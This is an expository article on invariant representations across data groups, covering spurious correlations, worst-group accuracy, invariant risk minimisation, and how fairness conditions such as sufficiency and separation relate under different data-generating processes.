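# Invariant representations across groups: when group membership adds nothing to the features, and what fails when it does

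## Why a model that is accurate on average can fail in some groups

In machine learning, an invariant representation is a set of features, computed from raw data, whose relation to the label stays the same in every group of the data. The groups may be hospitals, cameras or categories of people. Researchers look for such features because an ordinary model can be right about nearly all of its data and still wrong about most of one group. Many of their methods assume that once a model has the right features, knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction. Whether this assumption is true depends on where the data came from.

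### How a predictor learns from examples

In supervised prediction, a model learns from examples that come with the answer attached. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a label $y$, such as "cow" or "camel". The model is a function $f$ that takes an input and returns a prediction, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad that prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that its average is just the error rate. Training adjusts the model until the average loss over the $n$ training examples is as low as possible:

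$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a model to minimise its average loss over the training data. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that it is estimated from data. ERM is the default way to train almost any model, and it works well when new examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

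Most layers of an image classifier turn the pixels $x$ into a list of numbers, the representation $z = \phi(x)$, and the last layer turns $z$ into a label. Training determines both $\phi$ and the last layer, without a list of features specified in advance, so $z$ can include any information in the image that lowers the loss.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it lowered its training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

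The example of cows on a beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of running photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal.

The shape of the animal is a core feature, whose relation to the label is meant to be the same in every group. The landscape is a spurious feature, whose relation to the label changes from group to group. A spurious feature's correlation with the label can still be real. Cows do stand on grass in most of these pictures, so a model that uses the grass will do better on more pictures of the same kind. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can similarly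 improve a regression model's performance on data like its training data. This reliance becomes a problem when the mix of backgrounds changes.

It is less obvious why ERM uses the background when the animal's shape alone would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, sort earlier explanations into two kinds. In the first, the core feature (here, the shape) only partly predicts the label, so the most accurate classifier also uses the background. In the second, both features predict the label perfectly, but the background is simpler to learn and gradient descent favours simple rules.

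Nagarajan and colleagues then built tasks in which neither explanation applies. They split images of handwritten digits into two classes (the first five digits and the last five), ensured that a linear rule could separate the classes perfectly from the digits alone, and added a two-valued "colour" that tended to match the class. At test time they reversed the colours. The stronger the match was in training, the worse the classifier did on the reversed data. They trace this to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that the correlation creates in the training data, and show that in such easy tasks linear classifiers ignore the colour when both skews are absent.

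*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) also gives a more intuitive account for large models. A model big enough to fit every training example can learn the core feature, or it can learn the background and memorise the exceptions. If there are few exceptions and the background is the clearer signal, the second option takes less memorising. The paper's synthetic data had 3,000 points, and a spurious feature matched the label in nine tenths of them. Very large models fitted every training point but still got about 55% of the worst group wrong at test time, even though the training procedure gave the rare cases extra weight. The best smaller model, which could not fit every training point, got 28.5% wrong.

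### Groups, environments and the worst score

A group, written $g$, is a labelled part of the data, such as one hospital, one background or one demographic category. Papers on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for finding invariant features, use the word "environment" for a group and also for places and conditions absent from the training data.

Pooling data from different groups destroys information about which features are reliable. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries where 80% and 90% of cows, respectively, are pictured on green pasture. Suppose that camels stand on sand at the same rates and that the two animals are equally common. A green picture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. That difference suggests that the background is unreliable. If equal numbers of pictures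 from both countries are mixed together, the probability is 0.85, and the background looks like any other useful feature. In a third country where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, a model that labels green pictures as cows and sandy ones as camels would be right only 10% of the time.

Researchers often study the problem on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), and the training counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

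| Background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | $P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{background})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.984 |
| Water | 184 | 1,057 | 0.148 |

A rule that uses only the background, labeling every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) and wrong on the other 240. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so getting all of them wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

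Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, so it shows failures that the average can hide. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on Waterbirds with ERM, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group. When they stopped training early, the average was 93.8% and the worst group's accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule alone would give. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the smallest group is blond men, the fully trained network reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar gap on Waterbirds, with 57.3% accuracy in the worst group before any correction.

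Such correlations also mislead models trained on a large share of the web, not just those trained on an artificial dataset like Waterbirds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene, and generated images that contained them. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of the questions about these images correctly, against 85.5% on ordinary questions and 40.7% for random guessing. Selection explains part of that gap, since Yang and colleagues kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. But every model in the test showed a gap of at least 30 points, including o3, which was not one of those three.

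A model can score low on images with unusual backgrounds without relying on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines a benchmark of animals in settings that are easy or hard for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and finds that most of the errors come from confusing similar kinds of animal. To show that a model relies on a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue and hold everything else fixed.

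### Conditional probability and conditional independence

The last column of the Waterbirds table gives conditional probabilities. $P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{land})$ is the share of landbirds among the images with a land background, 3,498 out of 3,554. The probabilities in the two rows differ greatly, so the label depends on the background, and knowing the background would help someone guess the type of bird without seeing it.

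Now suppose that the guesser sees the bird clearly and can name its species. The label in Waterbirds depends on the species, and the background does not alter it. A mallard is a waterbird on a lake and a waterbird in a forest. So

$$P(y \mid \text{bird}, \text{background}) = P(y \mid \text{bird})$$

and the label is conditionally independent of the background given the bird. In general, two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. Both facts hold in the same dataset: the background is highly informative by itself and worthless once the bird is known.

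The label can be conditionally independent of the group given the features even when the features leave the label uncertain. For example, if seven in ten patients with a certain smudge on their X-ray had pneumonia at each of two hospitals, knowing the hospital would not help predict whether a patient with the smudge had pneumonia.

In work on Waterbirds, "group" usually means one of the four cells of the table, each a pair of label and background. This is convenient for scoring, but knowing the cell reveals the label, so no feature could make the cell redundant. In statements about independence, "group" therefore has to mean the background alone.

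### Groups already seen and groups never seen

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications. It distinguishes two goals for a model meant to perform well across groups, based on which groups appear at test time.

In subgroup robustness, also called subpopulation shift, every test group appears in the training data, perhaps rarely, and the aim is to do well in all of them. For example, a filter for toxic comments should work for comments about each of several demographic groups. The natural target is the worst-group risk, $\max_g R^g(f)$, where $R^g(f)$ is the expected loss in group $g$. If the worst-group risk is low, the expected loss stays low however the proportions of the groups change, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. Research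 on fairness often has the same target. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) defines groups by attributes such as race and sex, and considers both the worst score and the disparity between groups (the largest difference in performance).

In out-of-distribution generalisation the test groups are new. A developer trains a tumour detector on slides from a few hospitals and sends it to another. Koh and colleagues usually score this case by the average error over the new groups. Arjovsky and colleagues set a harder target, the worst-environment risk:

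$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f), \qquad R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

Here $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are the inputs and labels in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that might occur, including hypothetical ones. The formula looks almost the same as the worst-group risk, but a developer can estimate the worst-group risk from held-out data, whereas most environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ have produced no data. Some problems combine the two goals. In one WILDS task, a model must predict land use from satellite images taken in later years than the training images (new groups) and in every region of the world (groups seen in training).

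With data from a new environment, we can measure how much a model's error rises there. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the test images from cameras it had trained on and 41.04% of those from other cameras. Cropping the images to the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. The scenery around the animal therefore cannot fully explain the gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from site to site.

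An average over a new environment can hide failures just as an average over the training data can. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole fifth collection, models that did better on the first four also did better on the fifth (a correlation of 0.86). But on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the fifth collection, models that did better on the first four tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.60).

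Salaudeen and colleagues had searched for a subset with this property, which is a reason to doubt the result, but they checked it on models that were not used in the search, and random subsets did not show the property. The search worked better on some datasets than on others. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest such subset held 6% of the images. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a summary from the researchers' department, describes how such a reversal could happen. A model may learn to link a marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease, and then miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the marking.

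### The assumption that both goals lean on

The invariance assumption is that group membership adds no information about the label once we know a suitable representation of the input. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) make this assumption in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, which deals with under-represented groups. They allow the features and labels to be distributed differently in each group, but assume there is a representation $z = \phi(x)$ with $P(y \mid z, g) = P(y \mid z)$.

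The idea is older than deep learning. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same across environments, provided that nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. They use this invariance to search for the causes. They also point to the earlier notions of "autonomy" and "modularity" in economics and statistics, which go back at least to Trygve Haavelmo in 1944.

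Subgroup robustness is easier to achieve when group membership adds no information about $y$ beyond the features $z$, because one rule can then serve every group. $P(y \mid z)$ is the correct probability in each group, so a predictor that uses it loses nothing by not seeing the group, and examples from a large group are evidence about a small one. Accuracy can still differ between groups, since a hospital with blurrier X-rays will have more doubtful cases.

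Out-of-distribution generalisation requires a stronger assumption. The training data can show, at best, that the label probabilities given $z$ agree across the environments it includes. The developer has to assume that they will also agree in a new environment, such as another hospital.

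## What the assumption says, and how it can hold trivially

The invariance assumption is only that some representation $z = \phi(x)$ exists for which $P(y \mid z, g) = P(y \mid z)$ for every group $g$, or $Y \perp G \mid Z$ for short. Liu and colleagues make this assumption as background to introspective self-play, a training method in which a model also learns to predict whether an example comes from an under-represented group. They do not identify $\phi$, and they let $P(y \mid x, g)$, the label probability given the whole input and the group, differ between groups.

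Arjovsky and colleagues define the same idea through classifiers. A representation $\phi$ counts as invariant over a set of environments if a single classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in all of them at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

Here $\bar w \circ \phi$ is the predictor that computes $\phi(x)$ and then applies $\bar w$, and $R^e$ is its expected loss in environment $e$. For squared loss and cross-entropy, this is equivalent to a condition on average labels:

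$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \phi(X^e) = z] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \phi(X^{e'}) = z]$$

for every pair of environments and every value $z$ that occurs in both.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give the short proof in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. Under squared loss, the best prediction at a value $z$ is the average label there. If one classifier is optimal in two environments, their average labels must agree at every $z$ that occurs in both. Conversely, if the averages agree, setting $w(z)$ to the average label in any environment that contains $z$ makes $w$ optimal in every environment. Under logistic loss, the best prediction is the log-odds of the label, which determines the average, so the same argument applies.

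For a label with two values, the average determines the whole distribution, so the two definitions coincide. For a numerical label, the condition on averages is weaker. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ equals a feature $X_1$ plus noise whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both, so $X_1$ is invariant in their sense. But the spread of $Y$ around $X_1$ differs between the environments, so $P(y \mid z, g) = P(y \mid z)$ is false for $z = X_1$.

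### When the whole input suffices, and when features have to go

The easier case is covariate shift across groups, where $P(y \mid x, g) = P(y \mid x)$. The inputs may differ widely between groups, but a given input has the same label probabilities in every group, so the function $\phi$ can return $x$ unchanged.

ERM does well in this case, at least in principle. With pooled data it estimates a weighted average of the groups' own label probabilities:

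$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x, g)$ is the same for every group, so the average across groups is correct for each one. A flexible enough model with enough data is therefore already optimal in every group it has seen, and a developer doesn't need a special method.

The "enough data" condition matters, though. Waterbirds satisfies covariate shift if the group is the background, because the photograph already shows the background. But the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues, trained with only 56 images of waterbirds on land, got 40% of its worst group wrong. Shui, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups*, similarly warn that the guarantees for ordinary training may not hold for very large models with few examples per group.

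Liu and colleagues allow for a harder case, in which $P(y \mid x, g)$ varies with the group but some representation $z$ still satisfies the assumption. The weighted average is then wrong for at least one group, and $\phi$ has to discard information. Discarding information can make the group redundant when a feature is more reliable in some groups than in others. Someone who uses that feature would want to know the group to decide how far to trust it, and ignoring the feature removes that reason for knowing the group.

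### A worked example with a digit and a colour

Kamath and colleagues use an abstract version of a task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits tinted red or green. It has two features with two values each. The label $Y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The feature $X_1$ represents the digit's class (low or high) and differs from the label 25% of the time in every group. The feature $X_2$ represents the colour and differs from the label 10% of the time in group A and 20% of the time in group B. Given the label, the two errors are independent.

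In a sample of 2,000 images from each group, half with each label, some images have $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, so the digit and the colour point to different labels. In group A, $1{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.1 = 75$ of these images have $Y = 1$ and $1{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 = 225$ have $Y = -1$, so the probability that $Y = 1$ is 75 out of 300, or 0.25. In group B, the counts are 150 and 200, so the probability is 0.43. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table, including a column for a new group in which the colour differs from the label 90% of the time.

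| Known features | $P(Y=1)$ in group A | $P(Y=1)$ in group B | $P(Y=1)$ in the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

Only the digit gives the same probability in every column. The representation $z = x_1$ satisfies the assumption, and $z = (x_1, x_2)$ does not, although it contains $x_1$.

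ERM is given both features, but its predicted label always matches the colour, because the colour is the better guide in both training groups when the two features disagree. The colour rule is right on 85% of the training data (90% in group A and 80% in group B), compared with 75% for the digit. In the new group, the colour rule is right 10% of the time, while the digit is still right 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also calculate that the ERM predictor's squared loss in the new group is nearly twice that of a predictor that always gives even odds.

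If the model will only be used on groups A and B, discarding the colour is a mistake, because the colour rule is more accurate in both groups. Even in its worse group it gets 80%, against 75% for the digit. The invariant feature is the better choice only if the colour may become less reliable than the digit in some future group. So the assumption can be true without giving a developer who cares about subgroup robustness a reason to accept lower accuracy.

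### Representations that satisfy the assumption without being useful

In the two-feature example, a representation can only sort the four kinds of image into classes, and there are 15 ways to do this. Kamath and colleagues show that three of them are invariant over groups A and B. One sorts the images by digit. Another puts every image in the same class, so $z$ is constant. Half of the labels in each group are $1$, so the probability that the label is $1$ given this $z$ is 0.5 in both groups, and knowing the group doesn't change it.

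The remaining invariant representation is $z = x_1 x_2$, which records whether the digit and the colour agree. It depends on the colour, but agreement is equally likely for both labels, so knowing $z$ still leaves the label at even odds in every group. An invariant representation can therefore contain a spurious feature, as long as the feature is in a form that does not help predict the label.

A constant $z$ satisfies the invariance condition whenever the base rates, meaning the overall shares of each label, are the same in all groups. If the base rates differ, a constant fails, because the group then helps to predict the label. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) points out that something besides the invariance condition therefore has to make the representation predictive. IRM does this by looking for the invariant predictor with the lowest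 training loss, which in the example is the one that uses the digit.

A representation can predict well and still satisfy the assumption trivially. Suppose each image in the example also carries a watermark that identifies its group. Then $z = x$ satisfies the assumption automatically, because the image already reveals the group. No value of $x$ occurs in both groups, so there are no average labels to compare between groups at the same $x$. This $z$ includes the colour and has a lower training loss than the digit alone, so a search for the most accurate invariant representation would choose it.

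The assumption can hold even when the representation contains only the group. If $x$ reveals the hospital, a model could give every patient their hospital's average rate of disease. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call this kind of predictor pathological. They also prove that if a score is the average label given the group and any other features, however poor, then the group adds nothing to the score.

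Real inputs often nearly reveal the group. For example, a fixed wildlife camera photographs the same scenery every time, so the image largely identifies the camera. In such data, the claim that *some* $z$ satisfies the assumption is nearly trivial. It has content only with two further requirements. The representation must keep enough information to predict the label well, and the groups must overlap, meaning that the same values of $z$ occur in more than one group. With overlap, the groups' label probabilities at a given $z$ can differ, and we can detect such differences from data.

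Overlap also makes the assumption useful in practice. Examples from a large group are evidence about a small one only at values of $z$ that the two share. With the watermark, a model could learn separate rules for groups A and B and would have no rule for a third. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of its training inputs. One remedy they discuss is to assume that the classifier on top of $\phi$ is simple, for example linear, so that a pattern found in each group's own range might extend beyond it. The reason for applying the pattern to another group would then be the assumed simplicity of the classifier instead of overlap.

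### What it costs to ignore the group

The assumption may be only roughly true, so it is useful to measure how far it fails for a given $z$. A natural measure is the extra loss from predicting without group membership.

In log loss, the best group-blind predictor has an average loss of $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains given the representation. The best group-aware predictor has an average loss of $H(Y \mid Z, G)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

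$$H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid Z, G) = I(Y; G \mid Z)$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $Y \perp G \mid Z$. In squared loss the corresponding cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z, G] \,\big|\, Z\big)\big]$$

which measures how much the groups' average labels vary around their common average at the same $z$. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt derive this term with the full input $x$ in place of $z$. It is zero when the groups' averages agree, and also when $z$ reveals the group.

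In the two-feature example, ignoring the group raises the loss only slightly, even though the representation is far from safe. With equal amounts of data from groups A and B, the best group-blind predictor that uses both features has a log loss of 0.511 bits per image. Adding group membership as an input lowers this to 0.499, a difference of 0.012 bits. Dropping the colour would raise the loss by 0.30 bits, about 24 times as much. Group membership helps so little because the colour's error rates in the two training groups, 10% and 20%, are not far apart. The calculation does not depend on how the colour behaves in a third group.

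### Group sufficiency

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study the same condition with a score in place of $z$. A score $f(x)$ is a single number, such as the predicted probability that a defendant will reoffend. It satisfies group sufficiency if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X), G] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$$

For a label of 0 or 1, the left-hand side gives each group's calibration curve, which is the share of its members with a given score who have the label 1. Group sufficiency therefore means that all groups have the same calibration curve. Calibration within every group is stricter because the share must also equal the score. For example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must have the label 1.

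If a representation $z$ satisfies the invariance assumption, then the score $P(Y = 1 \mid z)$ satisfies group sufficiency and is calibrated in every group. Conversely, a score that satisfies group sufficiency is itself an invariant representation consisting of a single number. Both *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) and Creager and colleagues point out this connection between IRM and fairness.

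Zhao and colleagues describe a case where the condition failed on a large scale. Health systems used an algorithm to choose which of millions of patients should get extra care. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, so the score meant different things in the two groups. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of extra-care patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

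Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt ask when ordinary training leads to group sufficiency without any special effort. They define the sufficiency gap as the average distance between the two sides of the equation above, and prove that, in squared loss,

$$\text{sufficiency gap} \le 4\sqrt{L(f) - L^*}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the expected loss of the score, and $L^*$ is the loss of the best predictor that sees both the features and the group. A score whose loss is close to $L^*$ must therefore nearly satisfy group sufficiency. For a single group the bound is $2\sqrt{(L(f) - L^*)/P(g)}$, where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population. This bound is looser for smaller groups, and for a group that makes up 1% of the population it is five times as loose as the overall bound.

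The excess loss $L(f) - L^*$ has three parts: the loss from limited training data, the loss from a model class too narrow to contain the best group-blind predictor, and the loss from predicting with $x$ but not the group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt conclude that ERM achieves group sufficiency if the model class is rich, the sample is large, and the features approximately reveal the group. Covariate shift could replace the last condition, because ignoring the group then adds no loss either.

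They tested this with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, and on records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores came fairly close to group sufficiency for several choices of group, even when the model did not use the group as a feature.

Creager and colleagues object that these results assume a convex loss and so do not apply to neural networks. This seems too strong, because the theorem requires the loss to be convex in the score, not in the model's parameters, and it covers any score, however a developer obtained it. But a developer of a large network has no assurance that $L(f)$ is close to $L^*$ on new data, especially in small groups.

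Zhao and colleagues found sizeable gaps between groups after ordinary training (ERM). They measured how much two groups differ in how often positive predictions are right, did the same for negative predictions, and averaged the two differences. The gap was 0.173 on a set of toxic comments, 0.210 on CelebA and 0.160 on the census records. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, reduced these to 0.068, 0.088 and 0.032 while losing at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. But this measure uses yes-or-no predictions, so it can be large even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in every group. Suppose a model with calibrated scores flags everyone above 0.5, and the people it flags all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. Its positive predictions will be right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. The reported gaps could therefore occur even if the scores satisfy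 group sufficiency.

A nearly sufficient score can still rely on a spurious feature. In the two-feature example, the ERM score follows the colour, and its sufficiency gap over groups A and B is only 0.04.

### Two other conditions that go by the name of invariance

Many methods are designed to learn a representation $Z$ whose distribution is the same in every group, $Z \perp G$, or the same in every group among examples with the same label, $Z \perp G \mid Y$. Both conditions differ from the invariance assumption, and both can fail when the assumption is true.

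In the earlier X-ray example, seven in ten patients with the smudge have pneumonia at each of two hospitals. We also assume that one in ten patients without the smudge has pneumonia at both hospitals, and that the smudge appears in half of the patients at hospital 1 and a tenth of those at hospital 2.

| Condition | Name in fairness research | What to compare | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
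| $Y \perp G \mid Z$ | Sufficiency | Pneumonia among patients with the smudge | 70% | 70% |
| $Z \perp G$ | Independence, or demographic parity | Smudge among all patients | 50% | 10% |
| $Z \perp G \mid Y$ | Separation, or equalised odds | Smudge among patients with pneumonia | 87.5% | 43.8% |

The smudge fits the invariance assumption, but a method that required its frequency to match across hospitals would discard it. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to matching feature distributions. In their example with noise, the distribution of the invariant feature $X_1$ changes between environments, so matching would reject the feature that a good predictor needs. They add that matching within each label could work on their coloured digits, but only because the mix of digits and the base rates happen to be the same in every environment.

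The conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ. If $Y \perp G \mid Z$ and $Z \perp G$ both held, then each group's base rate would be

$$P(y \mid g) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\, P(z)$$

and nothing on the right depends on the group. So the base rates would have to be equal. Shui and colleagues cite a similar result for separation, which cannot hold together with sufficiency when base rates differ and every combination of features, label and group is possible.

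Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt quantify this conflict with the separation gap, the average difference between a group's mean score and the overall mean score among people with the same label. For the best group-aware score, the gap is at least $C \times Q$, where $Q$ is the average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate, and $C$ is the share of the label's variance that the features and group don't explain. With equally many patients at the two hospitals, the base rates are 40% and 16%, so $Q = 0.12$. $C$ is 0.625, so the lower bound is 0.075, which equals the actual gap. If the features determined the label completely, $C$ would be zero and the conflict would disappear.

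A public dispute over a score for predicting reoffending depended on this difference. ProPublica journalists found that the score had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants, which violates separation. The score's developer replied that the score was calibrated within each racial group.

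## Which ways of generating data make the assumption true

In the X-ray example, we assumed that seven in ten patients with the smudge had pneumonia at each hospital. Whether real groups share the same rate depends on what causes what, and on which part of that process differs between the groups.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal graphs to sort the ways data can be generated. An arrow in these graphs means that one variable directly affects another. In half of the cases, the features affect the label, as smoking affects the risk of a heart attack. In the other half, the anticausal cases, the label affects the features, as a disease produces symptoms. An unobserved factor that is more common in one group also affects the features or the label, but group membership itself doesn't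 cause anything in these graphs.

### Six ways for groups to differ

Suppose two clinics predict heart attacks from each patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habits, and one clinic has older patients. If nothing else that affects the risk differs between the clinics, patients with the same record have the same risk at both, which is called covariate shift. The best group-blind model is then as good as the best group-aware one, and it satisfies sufficiency. It generally violates separation, because patients at the clinic with the older population tend to get higher scores, even among those who went on to have heart attacks.

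Suppose two clinics don't record smoking, smoking is more common at one of them, and the recorded features have the same distribution at both. Patients with the same record then have a higher risk at the clinic with more smokers, a difference called outcome shift. The best group-blind model predicts an average of the two risks, which is too low at that clinic and too high at the other, so it violates both sufficiency and separation.

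Leaving out more features cannot fix this. The features have the same distribution at both clinics, so any representation $\phi$ computed from them does too. Such a representation can satisfy the invariance assumption only if the base rates are equal, and smoking makes them unequal. The only remedy is to record smoking or the clinic.

In label shift, the label causes the features in the same way everywhere but is more common in one group. Influenza might cause the same symptoms at two clinics while only one of them has an outbreak. Pfohl and colleagues simulate this case with a single feature that averages 1 in people with the label and −1 in people without it. A value of 0 is equally likely with or without the label, so the probability of the label at that value is just the group's base rate, which is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. Sufficiency therefore fails, but separation holds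 for any group-blind model, even an inaccurate one, because patients with influenza have the same distribution of symptoms, and therefore of scores, at both clinics.

In presentation shift, the label is equally common in every group but produces different features. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms are more severe in children and old people than in other adults. Pfohl and colleagues simulate an extreme version in which a feature value of 1 implies a label probability of 0.38 in one group and 0.88 in the other, so both sufficiency and separation fail.

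The last two cases are combinations. Complex causal shift combines covariate and outcome shift, and complex anticausal shift combines label and presentation shift.

| Case | What differs between groups | $Y \perp G \mid X$ | Best group-blind model satisfies sufficiency | Best group-blind model satisfies separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | No | No | No |
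| Complex causal shift | $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ | No | No | No |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | No | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | $P(x \mid y)$ | No | No | No |
| Complex anticausal shift | $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ | No | No | No |

"No" in the table means that the causal graph does not guarantee the property, though it could still hold by coincidence for particular numbers. The best group-aware model satisfies sufficiency in all six cases. The best group-blind model also satisfies it, whatever the graph, when the features almost reveal the group.

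The table concerns the whole input $x$, but the invariance assumption requires only that *some* representation works. If we read the digit-and-colour example as a label producing both a digit and a colour, it has presentation shift, because the label is equally common in both groups but the colour's error rate differs. The digit's error rate is the same in both groups, so the digit alone satisfies the assumption. A representation can remove presentation shift if the shift affects only some of the features and the others still predict the label.

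### The changes that IRM allows between environments

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the data with structural equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and so creates a new environment. They call an intervention valid if the causal graph still has no cycles, the variance of the label given its parents stays finite, and the average label given its parents does not change. The features may change in almost any way, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating younger patients. The condition on the average label rules out a hospital adopting a broader definition of the disease, or a drug that weakens the effect of smoking on the heart.

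The condition is of little use if the model cannot observe the parents. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways in which an unobserved cause of the label can vary between environments:

- The link between the cause and some visible sign of it changes. This is a valid intervention, and IRM should learn to ignore the sign.
- The effect of the cause on the label changes. This is invalid, and they expect IRM to fail.
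- The cause becomes more or less common. This is valid, because the label still depends on the cause in the same way, but the best prediction from the visible sign can change.

To see how the last of these does harm, suppose that a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of other people, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of others have stained fingers. In a town where half of the people smoke, 90% of people with stained fingers are smokers, and 28% of people with stained fingers have the disease. In a town where a tenth of the people smoke, those figures are 50% and 20%, although the biology is the same in both towns.

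If the label causes the features, it may have no parents in the model. The theory then requires the label's overall average to stay the same. For a binary label, this means every environment must have the same base rate, so label shift is not a valid intervention. Even with equal base rates, the only predictor that is invariant over all valid interventions is a constant, which isn't useful. This follows because Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor has this invariance if and only if it uses just the label's parents, since an intervention may change any other feature arbitrarily.

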